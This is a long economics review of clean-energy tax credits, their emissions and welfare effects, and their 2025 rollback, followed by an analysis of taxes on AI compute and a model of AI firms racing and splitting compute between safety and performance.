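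The Congressional Budget Office expected the climate provisions to cost $392 billion over ten years, including $271 billion for tax credits. But most of the credits had no cap, so the cost depended on how many people claimed them. Bistline and colleagues used a detailed model of the energy system to estimate that the credits would cost $781 billion over ten years, with a range from $244 billion to $1.07 trillion. Much of the difference comes from the credits for electric cars, which they estimated at $390 billion, compared with an official estimate of $14 billion. A car had to meet rules on where its battery came from to qualify for the full credit, but the Treasury later let leasing companies claim $7,500 for cars that didn't meet those rules.

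### When a clean subsidy raises emissions

A clean subsidy lowers the overall price of energy, so people use more of it, and this extra use can outweigh the switch away from dirty energy. For example, a company might open a factory that runs day and night because solar power is cheap, and gas plants would then supply it after dark.

Casey, Jeon and Traeger (2023), in *The Macroeconomics of Clean Energy Subsidies*, work out which effect is larger. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy and on how strongly total energy use responds to price. A subsidy reduces emissions only if the first number is larger than the second. In their model, a 1 percent fall in the price of energy raises its use by about 1.09 percent, so the elasticity of substitution has to exceed 1.09. For small changes in price,

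change in dirty energy use = (elasticity of substitution − 1.09) × clean share of energy spending × change in the price of clean energy.

Suppose clean energy makes up 40 percent of energy spending and a subsidy cuts its price by 10 percent. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.95, dirty energy use rises by about 0.6 percent. With an elasticity of 1.85, it falls by about 3 percent.

Casey and colleagues use these two elasticities in a model of the US economy with a permanent 20 percent subsidy, roughly what the law offered large solar farms. They also look for the best constant subsidy and the best constant tax on dirty energy. The table gives the effects relative to no policy, with welfare measured as the percentage change in consumption in every period that would make people equally better or worse off.

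| Policy | Elasticity of substitution | Emissions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent clean subsidy | 0.95 | +1.6% | −0.16% |
| 20 percent clean subsidy | 1.85 | −6.6% | about 0 |
| Best clean subsidy (11 percent) | 1.85 | −3.4% | +0.05% |
| Best tax on dirty energy (44 percent) | 1.85 | −40% | +0.7% |

At the lower elasticity, any clean-energy subsidy reduces welfare, and the government would do better to tax clean energy. At the higher elasticity, the 20 percent subsidy cuts emissions, but it draws so much extra labour and capital into energy production that the benefit disappears. The best subsidy recovers only about 7 percent of the gain from the dirty-energy tax.

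It is unclear which elasticity is more accurate. The lower one comes from a review of many earlier studies, and several well-known climate models use it. The higher one summarises estimates for separate industries, which are around 2 for electricity and between 1.5 and 3 elsewhere. The 2023 paper calls the values that produce higher emissions "standard", but Casey and colleagues describe them only as commonly used in a later abstract.

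How strongly total energy use responds to price matters just as much. Casey and colleagues chose a value of 1.09 to match how energy use and spending have moved together over the long run, when people have time to replace buildings and machines. That is high compared with the 0.2 that Fischer and Newell used for electricity, or the 0.4 in their updated model. With either of those lower values, a subsidy would reduce emissions even if the elasticity of substitution were 0.95.

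The model that Bistline and colleagues use instead fixes the demand for services such as driving and heating, so cheap electricity cannot lead people to drive more. In that model, US CO2 emissions in 2030 are 35 percent below their 2005 level with the law and 29 percent below without it. The true effect may be smaller if people use more energy when it is cheaper. But the law seems unlikely to raise emissions unless substitution is difficult and total energy use is very sensitive to price.

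Better storage would make substitution easier, because solar power could then replace gas at night. Gentile (2023) finds that the elasticity of substitution isn't constant and depends heavily on storage, which companies underprovide without government support. In her model, the law's clean energy subsidies raise the share of clean energy in the short run but are not enough to solve intermittency. The best policy moves all energy research away from dirty technology, much of it into storage, and raises the initial clean share from 25 to 70 percent.

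### When electricity already costs too much

Bistline and colleagues note that if total demand is fixed and all fossil power is equally dirty, a $10 credit per MWh of clean power has the same effect on emissions as a $10 tax per MWh of fossil power. Neither condition holds exactly in the United States. For example, generating electricity in Wyoming emits about eight times as much CO2 per MWh as in Washington state, which has a lot of hydropower, but the credit is the same in both places.

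When demand is not fixed, a subsidy also increases electricity use, and this increase accounted for more than half of the subsidy's extra cost in Fischer and Newell's model. But the extra use may not be wasteful, because consumers are already overcharged for electricity, as Borenstein and Kellogg describe. On average, American households pay about 8 cents per kWh more than the wholesale price, and most already pay more than the cost of generating another kWh plus all the damage it causes.

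An example with invented numbers shows how this can favour a subsidy. Suppose a kWh costs 4 cents to generate and does 3 cents of harm, so the efficient price is 7 cents. The utility adds 8 cents for its fixed costs and charges 12 cents. Households go without uses of electricity that are worth 10 cents to them and would cost society only 7. A carbon price of 3 cents raises the retail price to 15 cents and discourages more of these uses. A clean energy subsidy that lowers the wholesale price by 1 cent reduces the retail price to 11 cents, which is closer to the efficient price.

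The effect is stronger when electricity competes with other fuels. Borenstein and Kellogg report that gasoline typically sells for less than its full cost to society. A carbon price on electricity alone makes electric cars more expensive to run and may keep drivers in gasoline cars, whereas a clean power subsidy does the reverse.

Both problems have more direct solutions. Utilities could recover their fixed costs through a monthly charge that doesn't depend on use, and the government could apply the carbon price to gasoline as well. Borenstein and Kellogg don't calculate how often a subsidy would be the more efficient policy without those reforms.

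A subsidy's design can also reduce its value. A wind farm that earns a $33 credit per MWh has a reason to keep running even if it must pay customers up to $33 per MWh to take the power. Bistline and colleagues expected the law to make such negative prices more common. A credit for construction costs avoids that problem, but it gives companies less reason to build where the wind is strongest. Borenstein and Kellogg cite evidence that wind farms with a production credit generate more power for the same investment than farms that received a construction grant.

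### Learning, foreign emissions and voters

Even allowing for price effects, the economic case for using subsidies instead of a carbon tax depends mostly on whether companies learn from building clean energy equipment in ways that also benefit others. Bistline and colleagues compare the two policies in a model of the whole economy in which clean energy subsidies raise output and wages while a carbon tax lowers them. Without such learning, the best policy is still a carbon tax with no subsidy, because the subsidy's advantage in output doesn't make up for the damage from emissions. Learning justifies adding a subsidy to the tax, but a subsidy alone beats a carbon tax only if the learning effect is strong.

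Casey and colleagues add that learning does not change the condition under which a subsidy cuts emissions. If clean and dirty energy are poor substitutes, a subsidy may be worth paying because it makes equipment cheaper, yet still increase pollution.

Learning is more valuable when other countries benefit too. The United States produces less than 15 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so Borenstein and Kellogg argue that its most important contribution may be technology that poorer countries can afford. Americans also gain when those countries emit less. A model that counts only US emissions leaves out this benefit, which could be large if American demand lowers world prices, as German demand helped do for solar panels. The benefit is probably smaller for mature technologies that other countries are already building on a large scale.

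Supporters also mention competition with China. Legal Planet's *The Compelling Case for Clean Energy Subsidies* (2026) argues that the credits would help America compete in the industries of the future and avoid many billions of dollars a year in harm to health and the environment. The law paid extra for American-made materials, but favouring them can conflict with cutting emissions cheaply. Bistline and colleagues find that limiting imports slows investment in clean energy, and that choosing more expensive domestic equipment makes sense only if it brings some other benefit.

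The political argument for subsidies is that voters will accept them but not taxes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is critical of the subsidies, agrees that emissions taxes do badly in elections because they raise the price of gasoline and heating. Borenstein and Kellogg explain that a carbon tax concentrates losses on high-emitting firms and people who use a lot of energy, and that it's very hard to identify and compensate the individual losers. A subsidy spreads its cost across all taxpayers, who are less likely to notice it. If a carbon tax cannot pass, a subsidy should be compared with no policy, and it can be the better option even if it recovers only a small share of the best achievable gain.

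### Paying for what would have happened anyway

Much of the subsidy money went, or would have gone, to people who would have invested without it. *Inframarginal Investments with Clean Energy Subsidies* (Bistline and Watten, 2024) compares forecasts from 11 energy models, each run with and without the law.

| | Clean power | Electric cars |
|---|---|---|
| Share that would have happened anyway, average | 49% | 81% |
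| Range across models | 28–72% | 67–93% |
| Average cost to the government through 2035 | $450 billion | $420 billion |
| Average cost to society per ton of CO2 avoided | $96 | $310 |

The average power credit is $23 per MWh, but the government pays $48 for each MWh that the credit adds. The average electric car credit is about $6,000, but the government pays $23,700 for each additional electric car. A larger share of the car credits goes to people who would have bought anyway, because many households would save money by driving electric even without a credit.

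Bistline and Watten also use past investment to estimate the share of subsidised power capacity that would have been built anyway. The value of the wind credit changed too little between 2010 and 2019 for them to measure its effect, so they study how companies responded to local electricity prices and assume that a dollar from a credit has the same effect as a dollar from a customer. In states without a binding renewables quota, a credit of $27.50 per MWh increases new wind capacity by 205 percent, so about a third of the subsidised capacity (100/305) needed no subsidy. For solar, the increase is 77 percent and the share is 56 percent, but this estimate is less reliable because it changes with the statistical method.

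In states with a binding quota, theory implies that the whole credit goes to projects that companies would have built anyway. The quota already determines how much renewable power they need, so the credit only makes it cheaper to comply. The data are consistent with this.

The forecasts for cars are more uncertain. Bistline and colleagues expected electric cars to reach 44 percent of new sales in 2030 with the law and 32 percent without it, while a 2022 government forecast put the share at under 7 percent. If the share would have been that low without the credits, they caused many more purchases than the models suggest. But early research on actual purchases, cited by Bistline and Watten, found that 67 to 77 percent of the car credits went to people who would have bought an electric car anyway.

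These payments reduce welfare mainly through the cost of raising public money. At the Norwegian figure of 20 cents per dollar, raising the $48 paid for an extra MWh costs society about $10. If that MWh avoids 0.6 tons of CO2, as in Fischer and Newell's model, the cost per ton rises by about $16, from $96 to $112. This is still near the low end of the $100 to $360 per ton range of damage estimates that Bistline and Watten use. The car credits cost $310 per ton even before adding the cost of raising public money, so they are worth paying only if the damage is near the top of that range.

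### The 2025 cutback

In July 2025 President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which ended the credits for electric cars after September and most credits for home improvements at the end of the year. Wind and solar projects could still qualify if construction began by 4 July 2026 or they started operating by the end of 2027. The act kept the credits for batteries, nuclear power and carbon capture but added restrictions on foreign suppliers.

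Forecasts made with and without the original law give an upper limit on the cutback's effect. In the 11 models, companies add 23 to 117 gigawatts of clean capacity a year through 2035 with the credits, and 13 to 61 without them. Complete repeal would remove 28 to 72 percent of the new capacity, depending on the model. In the model that Bistline and colleagues use, it would leave US emissions in 2035 at 33 percent below their 2005 level instead of 41 percent. The cutback should have a smaller effect than complete repeal, because some credits remain and many wind and solar projects had time to qualify.

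Campaigners argued both for and against the credits. The Environmental Defense Fund's *The Economic Case for Preserving Clean Energy Tax Incentives* cites a January 2025 estimate by the consultancy Aurora Energy Research that removing the credits would eliminate a net 97,000 clean energy jobs across 31 states. That estimate came before the final law and did not cover its exact terms. Job losses are also a poor measure of welfare, since some workers would find other jobs and taxpayers would save money. Against the credits, the R Street Institute's *The Abatement Costs of the IRA Energy Subsidies Are Rising* argues that they were becoming worse value, because claims were rising while opportunities to displace fossil fuels were shrinking.

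The cutback removed some of the least effective spending, since the car credits had the highest share of purchases that would have happened anyway. It kept the carbon capture credit, without which Bistline and Watten find that little investment would happen. But it ended support for new wind farms, and in states without quotas, most of these depended on the credit. With no carbon price to replace them, ending the power credits probably reduced welfare, unless damage from CO2 is at the low end of the estimates or people use much more energy when it gets cheaper.

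### Whether subsidies last longer than taxes

The Inflation Reduction Act's car credits lasted about three years in their 2022 form, even though the act created many recipients, whom supporters of subsidies often expect to defend them. The Senate passed both the original law and the cutback by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

The older wind credit has lasted longer, but Congress, which created it in 1992, had let it expire six times by 2015, renewing it each time. Bistline and colleagues cite an analysis showing that new installations fell by 76 to 93 percent in the years after it expired. A subsidy that repeatedly expires and is renewed is less useful to investors than one they can rely on, for the reasons Rezai and van der Ploeg give in their work on commitment.

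Carbon taxes can be repealed too. The Canadian province of British Columbia introduced one in 2008 and used much of the revenue to cut other taxes. The rate rose to 80 Canadian dollars per ton, but the province abolished the tax for consumers in April 2025. Large industrial emitters still pay for some of their emissions. The consumer tax lasted almost 17 years, far longer than the car credits. A few cases can't establish which kind of policy usually lasts longer, but they give little support to the claim that subsidies are safe from repeal.

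Subsidies may still have more lasting effects than a carbon tax, because wind farms remain after the payments stop. Ricks and Kay (2025) find in *Time-Limited Subsidies* that a wind farm's output falls by only 5 to 10 percent when its ten-year credit ends. Equipment bought because of a carbon tax also stays in use, but repealing the tax immediately removes the reason to run a gas plant instead of a coal plant.

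## Taxes on AI compute and the problem of taxing a stand-in for harm

A compute tax charges for something that only tends to accompany harm. A carbon tax charges for the harm itself, since a ton of CO2 does the same damage wherever it comes from. Fuel-economy rules for cars have the same weakness as a compute tax, and economists have measured the resulting welfare loss.

### Cars that last longer than others

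American fuel-economy rules act like a tax that rises with a car model's fuel use per mile. But a car's lifetime emissions also depend on how far people drive it before scrapping it. The rules treat two models with the same fuel rating alike, even if one is driven twice as far over its lifetime and so emits twice as much CO2. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, find that such rules recover only about a quarter to a third of the welfare gain from a policy that also accounts for how long each model lasts.

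The method needs little information. The loss from setting a tax at the wrong rate grows with the square of the error, and a regression finds the straight line with the smallest sum of squared errors. A regression of each product's true harm on the variable that the government can tax therefore gives the best available tax rates. The R², the share of the variation in harm that the line accounts for, is also the share of the possible gain that the tax captures, and it is 0.29 for the cars.

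That share starts from the best flat tax, which charges every product the average harm, and not from having no policy. The result also depends on several conditions:

- the harm from one unit of each product stays the same whatever the tax;
- demand is linear, costs per unit are constant, and there is no other market failure;
- products that the tax overcharges are neither more nor less sensitive to price than products it undercharges;
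- products with similar errors in their tax rates are not especially close substitutes for each other.

Even a perfect tax on each new car would fall short of the first best because, unlike a gasoline tax, it would not affect when owners scrap their cars.

Some stand-ins for harm work well. Jacobsen and colleagues find that a policy based on old, less accurate laboratory ratings of fuel economy would achieve more than 95 percent of the gain from one based on the new ratings. A tax on a stand-in works less well the more of the variation in harm the stand-in misses.

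### Five invented AI systems

The same calculation works for a compute tax. Suppose companies sell subscriptions to five AI systems, which differ in how much compute a subscription requires and how much harm it does to outsiders.

| System | Compute | Harm | Best tax based on compute | Error in the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
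| E | 5 | 7 | 6 | −1 |

The best tax charges 1 per subscription plus 1 per unit of compute. Its squared errors add up to 16, compared with 26 for a flat tax of 4, the average harm. The R² is 1 − 16/26, or 0.38, so linking the tax to compute achieves 38 percent of the welfare gain that the flat tax misses.

The share recovered is much higher when measured from no policy. With no tax, the error for each system equals its harm, and the squared errors add up to 106. If all five systems respond equally to price and users don't switch between them, the flat tax recovers 1 − 26/106, or 75 percent, of the gain from charging each system for its own harm. The tax based on compute recovers 85 percent. Most of the gain comes from making AI more expensive on average, and basing the tax on compute adds about ten percentage points.

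This favourable result depends on harm being widespread. Suppose instead that only one of the five systems does harm, at 20 per subscription, as might happen if the danger comes mainly from the most capable system. The best tax in proportion to compute then recovers 45 percent of the gain if the harmful system is the one with the most compute, but only 2 percent if it is the one with the least.

Jacobsen and colleagues show that R² overstates the gain when products with similar values of the taxed variable are close substitutes. This seems likely for AI systems that use similar amounts of compute, since a customer who needs one of the largest systems will probably compare it with other large ones.

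### How well compute tracks risk

Nobody can yet run this regression on real AI systems, because there are no reliable estimates of the harm each one is likely to do. The available evidence is about how compute relates to a system's capabilities, which are only one part of risk.

At any one time, that link is fairly strong. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) note that performance tends to improve as developers use larger models and more data, so they expect the companies with the most compute to reach human-level AI first. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof also treats total compute as a good guide to capability, but doubts that each operation does equal harm, as each ton of carbon does. An operation used for research at a leading laboratory may be much more dangerous than one at a small start-up.

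Two identical training runs can add different amounts of risk. A reader commenting on *Data taxation*, a proposal to slow progress towards human-level AI, points out that the first company to reach a new level of capability creates a large additional risk, while later companies with similar models add less. A tax on training compute would charge them all the same, or would charge the first company less if it found a method that used less compute.

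The link between compute and capability also weakens as methods improve. American export controls limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, which affected them somewhat like a high price on compute. Bornstein and Bedi describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek responded with designs that use only part of a model for each calculation and compress the data it holds in memory. Its models performed about as well as leading systems at a fraction of the cost. Such savings reduce the tax a developer pays without reducing what its system can do, though in most industries they would be a welcome response to a tax.

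Suppose a training run incurs $100 million in compute tax, and each year better methods halve the compute needed for the same capability. After three years, a developer could train an equally dangerous system and pay only $12.5 million in tax. The government could restore the original charge by raising the rate eightfold, but weather forecasters and drug researchers would pay the higher rate too.

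Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, creates a similar gap. The small model can acquire some of the large one's abilities with much less compute. If those include the dangerous abilities, the harm shifts towards models trained with little compute, where a tax has the least effect. The owner of the large model has already paid tax on its training, but that doesn't deter a second developer from distilling it.

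A tax on training also misses the compute used to run a trained system. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that answering ChatGPT users' 2.5 billion daily questions takes roughly 10²⁷ operations a year, a total that the largest training runs were approaching when they wrote. They call the estimate conservative, partly because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use more. Customers can get quite different capabilities from the same trained model, depending on how much compute they pay for.

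A tax on final training runs also omits the research that comes before them. felipecalerof puts the final run at about 10 percent of a laboratory's research and development compute, though this figure comes mainly from one estimate for one laboratory in one year. If it is typical, the tax leaves out nine-tenths of the compute that produces better methods.

### Taxes to raise money or protect jobs

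Most AI taxes that American politicians now propose have aims other than reducing the risk from dangerous systems. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options including taxes on chips, data centres' electricity and tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process. The purposes include raising revenue, discouraging layoffs and making data centres pay for costs they impose on their neighbours.

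A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), would tax large AI companies on token use. Companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services, whichever raises more (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Those rates apply when unemployment is 5 percent or less and rise with unemployment. The money would create jobs in fields such as construction and child care. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would set up a trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Bill Gates has also called for a tax on tokens and robots because he thinks the current tax system encourages companies to replace people with machines.

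Rates this low would hardly slow AI development. If companies passed the whole 2 percent on to customers, and customers cut their use by 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, use would fall by about 2 percent. Gordon and Patel explain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax can't both sharply reduce AI use and raise a lot of money, because a sharp reduction leaves little to tax.

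Economists who want AI to contribute more revenue often prefer to tax the services that consumers buy instead of the computing behind them. *Future tax policy*, by Korinek and Lee Lockwood, distinguishes final services from investment in productive equipment. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax along these lines. At a 10 percent rate, a provider that charges $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents. Companies that buy AI to produce something else would not pay the tax.

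That exemption makes sense in a tax on consumption but would badly weaken a tax on risk, because a dangerous system harms outsiders whether the customer is a household or a company. There is also no sale to tax when a laboratory trains a new model for its own research.

### Taxes to slow dangerous development

Proposals aimed at reducing danger are rarer. An early one is *Brian Slesinsky on AI taxes (from my email)* (Slesinsky, 2023). Slesinsky worried about people letting AI systems run automatically with no one in charge. The high price of the best models limited such experiments at the time, and he wanted governments to prepare a tax for when the price fell.

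felipecalerof offers a more detailed plan, for use only if evidence of serious danger emerges. Each company would face a fixed limit on the compute it can spend on research and development in a year. Below that limit, a tax would start at a high threshold and rise steeply, so small companies would pay nothing. A separate limit on single training runs would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one enormous model.

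felipecalerof combines limits with a tax because it is uncertain how harm grows with compute. If harm rises smoothly, a tax works well because the most valuable projects continue and the least valuable stop. If crossing some level of capability could cause a catastrophe, a limit is safer, since officials cannot be sure how much compute companies will buy at a given tax rate. felipecalerof therefore uses the limits for sudden dangers and the tax for wider social disruption. The case for the tax is weaker if the companies willing to pay the most are also doing the most dangerous work, because that work would continue under the tax.

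The effect of a tax also depends on when it ends. Chips and methods keep improving while the tax holds back development, so progress may speed up once the government removes it. A tax that ends before systems become dangerous could give society no extra time to prepare, so it would have to stay in force while developers pass through the dangerous stage. Some of the speed-up would come before the tax ends, because companies become willing to pay more for compute as it becomes more useful. For the same reason, the tax slows them less each year.

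To address job losses, felipecalerof proposes a different tax on AI use that rises with a system's capability. A flat token tax would also fall on weaker systems that help workers instead of replacing them, and would do little about catastrophic risk, which depends more on a system's capability than on how many people use it.

### Lost productivity and harmless uses

Critics object that a compute tax makes useful work more expensive. Albrecht (2026), *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, relies mainly on a standard result in tax theory that governments should not tax goods that companies use to make other goods. Compute is used in drug discovery, medical imaging and fraud detection, so taxing it raises costs in all of them. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, adds that higher costs would slow the spread of AI at a time when official forecasts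 put American productivity growth at only 1.4 percent a year.

The theoretical result concerns how to raise revenue efficiently and does not rule out a charge for harm to third parties. It is therefore a strong argument against a compute tax that funds general spending, but a much weaker one against a tax that corrects for danger. The blogger Bayesian Investor, replying to Albrecht, accepts that a compute tax is inefficient and defends it only as a temporary source of money if AI suddenly destroys many jobs and a debt crisis threatens. This defence doesn't depend on whether AI systems are dangerous.

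The more serious problem Albrecht raises for a tax on risk is that compute may also benefit outsiders. Chip makers learn from experience, and AI enables later inventions whose value its developers don't capture. The right charge is then the harm minus the outside benefit, and this charge could be negative. Albrecht distrusts such arguments, though, because people can claim outside benefits or harms for almost anything.

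Suppose each subscription in the original five-system example also brings outsiders a benefit of 3. The correct charges become −2, 3, −1, 1 and 4, so systems A and C should be subsidised. The R² is still 0.38, but the compute-based tax now recovers 48 percent of the best achievable gain, down from 85 percent, and the flat tax recovers only 16 percent. Telling systems apart becomes much more important when some do more good than harm.

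Exempting small users, as felipecalerof suggests, avoids taxing many harmless uses. If only the largest system is dangerous, a tax on that system alone could recover the whole welfare gain. But the exemption works only if dangerous systems stay above the threshold, and better methods and distillation both reduce the compute such systems need.

### Moving computing abroad

A country that taxes compute may drive it elsewhere. Albrecht expects training to move to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever electricity and taxes are low, and ITIF reports that companies are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico as American officials resist new data centres. If the harm is local, such as pressure on water supplies, the taxing country still benefits when a data centre leaves. But a catastrophe caused by AI could cross borders, so moving the computing might not make anyone safer.

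In the earlier compute-tax example, each unit of compute caused harm of 4, and the best tax raised welfare by 80. Suppose that half of the computing the tax drives out moves abroad and does the same harm there. Each unit driven out then reduces total harm by only 2 on average. The best tax falls to 2, and the welfare gain falls to 20. A government that ignored relocation and kept the tax at 4 would not raise welfare at all.

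Bayesian Investor replies that data centres take years to move and that some must stay close to their users to respond quickly. This makes a short emergency tax more practical, but companies can react sooner when choosing where to build their next data centre. felipecalerof thinks slowing development could work either under an international agreement or if the United States had a large enough lead over China to act alone.

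Irwin and colleagues propose collecting the token tax where customers use AI, regardless of which country hosts the model. A company could not escape the tax on its American customers by moving its servers to Brazil. This largely solves the relocation problem for a tax on use, but it does not cover research and training. A government could tax imported AI services on the compute used to train the model, although its officials would have to verify that figure in another country.

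### Measuring compute and choosing who pays

A law that taxes compute has to define it. Albrecht asks whether the tax would apply to a computer rendering a video game or a phone correcting spelling. Companies can avoid a narrowly defined tax by relabelling their work, while a broad definition covers almost every device with a processor.

A compute tax can easily be defined in a way that measures the wrong thing. Kelly's bill taxes "computational processing" but defines one unit as 10 kilobytes of data, a choice Leahey (2026) highlights as odd. Kilobytes measure how much data is processed, not how much computation that takes. A simple program might process 10 kilobytes with tens of thousands of operations, while a large language model might need more than a quadrillion.

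Tokens are not a uniform unit either, because models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number also varies by language. Providers can misreport their counts because customers usually see only the final answer, not the steps behind it. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud companies that run the models check the counts from outside. If that failed, they would charge a rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would have auditors examine the system from the inside. But many AI developers own their data centres, so they would be checking their own counts.

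Research compute is even harder to audit because it is spread over many experiments. felipecalerof suggests estimating it by subtracting the compute that serves customers from the total a company owns. A company could evade the tax by reporting research compute as compute that serves customers, or by splitting itself into smaller companies that each stay below the threshold. Disguising a single huge training run would be more difficult. Electricity is easy to meter, but Faivre and Cen point out that it is much harder to separate a data centre's AI use from its other uses.

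Who pays the tax determines which decisions it can influence. A tax on new chips is relatively easy to collect from importers or data-centre operators, but it does not discourage them from using chips they already own. A token tax covers everyday use but not research. Models that anyone can download limit how high a tax on AI services can be set and how much use it can cover, because customers can run them on their own computers if commercial services become too expensive.

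The company that pays the tax may not bear its cost. It can raise its prices, and its business customers can raise theirs, so Gordon and Patel expect the cost of a token tax to spread through the economy. Albrecht argues that if investors can easily move their money elsewhere, much of the burden falls on workers through lower wages. Who bears the cost matters when the goal is revenue because it determines who becomes poorer, but when the goal is safety, it matters more that whoever controls a system's design has a reason to make it less harmful.

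### How far a compute tax falls short

The 85 percent figure in the original five-system example leaves out that reason because the R² method assumes that the harm from each unit is fixed. Safety techniques can reduce that harm, but a compute tax, like the earlier tax on coal, does not encourage their use.

Suppose each of the five systems has 100 subscribers and loses 5 for every one-unit rise in price. Without any safety technique, charging each system for its harm gains 265, and the compute tax gains 225. Now suppose a technique can remove half of any system's harm at a cost equal to a tenth of that harm. The charge for harm leads every provider to adopt it, which raises the gain to 895. The compute tax still gains 225, so it now recovers only 25 percent of the gain from charging for harm. If half of the computing it drives out moves abroad and does the same harm there, the share is 6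 percent.

A compute tax might even discourage safety work, since testing and monitoring also use compute. But quevivasbien argues in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* that more expensive compute could favour safety if the compute needed for safety rises quickly with performance.

Governments could restore some of the missing incentive by combining the tax with a safety subsidy, as in the two-part instrument described earlier. felipecalerof would let companies do more research if they showed they could manage the resulting risks. Bornstein and Bedi suggest a deposit that a developer gets back with interest if its system causes no safety problems for a set period. Each of these makes payment depend on safety as well as compute, so officials would again have to judge how safe a system is.

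Officials would not have to judge harm precisely. If no safety technique existed and they misjudged every system's harm by 2, a price on risk would recover 81 percent of the best achievable gain, slightly less than the compute tax. With the technique available, the same rough price would recover 94 percent, compared with 25 percent for the compute tax, provided that officials could tell which systems used the technique and charged them less. The compute tax's main weakness is therefore that developers cannot reduce their bills by making systems safer, rather than that compute measures harm inaccurately. A price on risk would reward safety improvements only if tests could detect them, which is doubtful because current tests are unreliable.

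## Compute prices in a model of firms racing to build AI

A compute tax does not directly reward developers for making their systems safer, but it may change how they divide compute between safety and performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study that choice in a model of firms racing to develop a dangerous technology. In their model, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely only if safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance improves.

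### How the race works

Each firm buys compute and uses some of it to improve performance and the rest to improve safety. The results are

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety odds = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

The safety odds are the chance that the firm avoids causing a disaster divided by the chance that it causes one, so odds of 9 mean a 90 percent chance of avoiding it. A and B measure how productive the firm is at each task. The exponents have the following meanings:

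- α is the percentage by which the odds rise when the firm uses 1 percent more safety compute.
- β is the percentage by which performance rises when the firm uses 1 percent more performance compute.
- θ is the percentage by which the odds fall when performance rises by 1 percent.

A high θ means powerful systems are much harder to make safe than weak ones. But θ could be close to zero or negative, for example if customers reject driverless cars that aren't both capable and safe.

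A firm's chance of winning the race is its share of all firms' performance, so a firm that performs twice as well as its only rival has a two in three chance of winning. The winner receives a fixed prize. If there is a disaster, nobody receives the prize and every firm bears a further cost. In the main version of the model, any firm can cause a disaster, so if two firms each have odds of 9 to 1 of avoiding one, the chance that both avoid it is 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9). In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

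### When a higher price reduces the risk

Substituting the first equation into the second shows that the odds are proportional to

(safety compute)^α ÷ (performance compute)^(θβ).

If a firm halves both uses of compute, the top of this fraction falls by a factor of 2^α and the bottom by a factor of 2^(θβ). The odds improve only if the bottom falls by more, which requires θβ > α, or

θ > α/β.

Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical firms, a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely under exactly this condition.

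Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so α/β is 1. If a firm halves both uses of compute, its odds rise by about 19 percent when θ is 1.5, stay the same when θ is 1, and fall by about 16 percent when θ is 0.5.

Firms also change how they split their compute, which weakens the effect. In a worked example that isn't in the paper, two identical firms each start with odds of 9 and lose only the prize in a disaster. Doubling the compute price cuts their compute by about half. When θ is 1.5, the odds rise by about 10 percent, instead of the 19 percent they would rise if the split stayed fixed, because firms that have become safer devote a smaller share of their compute to safety. When θ is 0.5, the odds fall by about 11 percent instead of 16, because the firms devote a larger share to safety.

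The direction of the effect therefore depends on three exponents, and only β has much evidence behind it. Experiments have repeatedly shown that neural networks' performance improves with compute roughly as the model assumes. Jensen and colleagues cite similar evidence for safety on a few benchmarks, but they don't estimate θ. They think a strong conflict between safety and performance is probably more likely, which would favour a compute tax if θ is high enough.

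The number of firms may matter too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses once the number of firms passes a critical level. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) explains that when there are few firms, extra resources can leave them room to invest in safety as well as capability. When there are many, competition pushes them towards speed, and they may keep racing even if they expect the technology to do more harm than good. A compute tax is therefore more likely to reduce risk when many firms are racing.

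### Subsidising one firm

A government might instead offer cheap compute to a single firm. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount makes disaster as unlikely as the government wants, as long as firms lose more than the prize in a disaster. Rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured firm doesn't need to concentrate on performance and can invest heavily in safety.

This result depends on the prize being fixed. If the firm also values having a more powerful system, or having it sooner, it may keep improving performance after its rivals have fallen behind.

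A small discount can increase the risk unless θ is low. The favoured firm has more compute but still faces competition, and its rival may neglect safety to keep up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found the same effect when pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game cannot show how large companies would behave, but the result supports the model's assumption about competitive pressure.

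When the government can afford only a moderate discount, the best recipient depends on how the firms differ. Jensen and colleagues consider a discount of half the compute price when one firm gets twice the performance of the other from the same compute. If any firm can cause a disaster and θ is low, helping the less productive firm is safer, because both firms are then willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the weaker one to take risks. If θ is higher, helping the more productive firm is safer because it relieves the pressure on the likely winner. At the highest values of θ, it is best to help neither.

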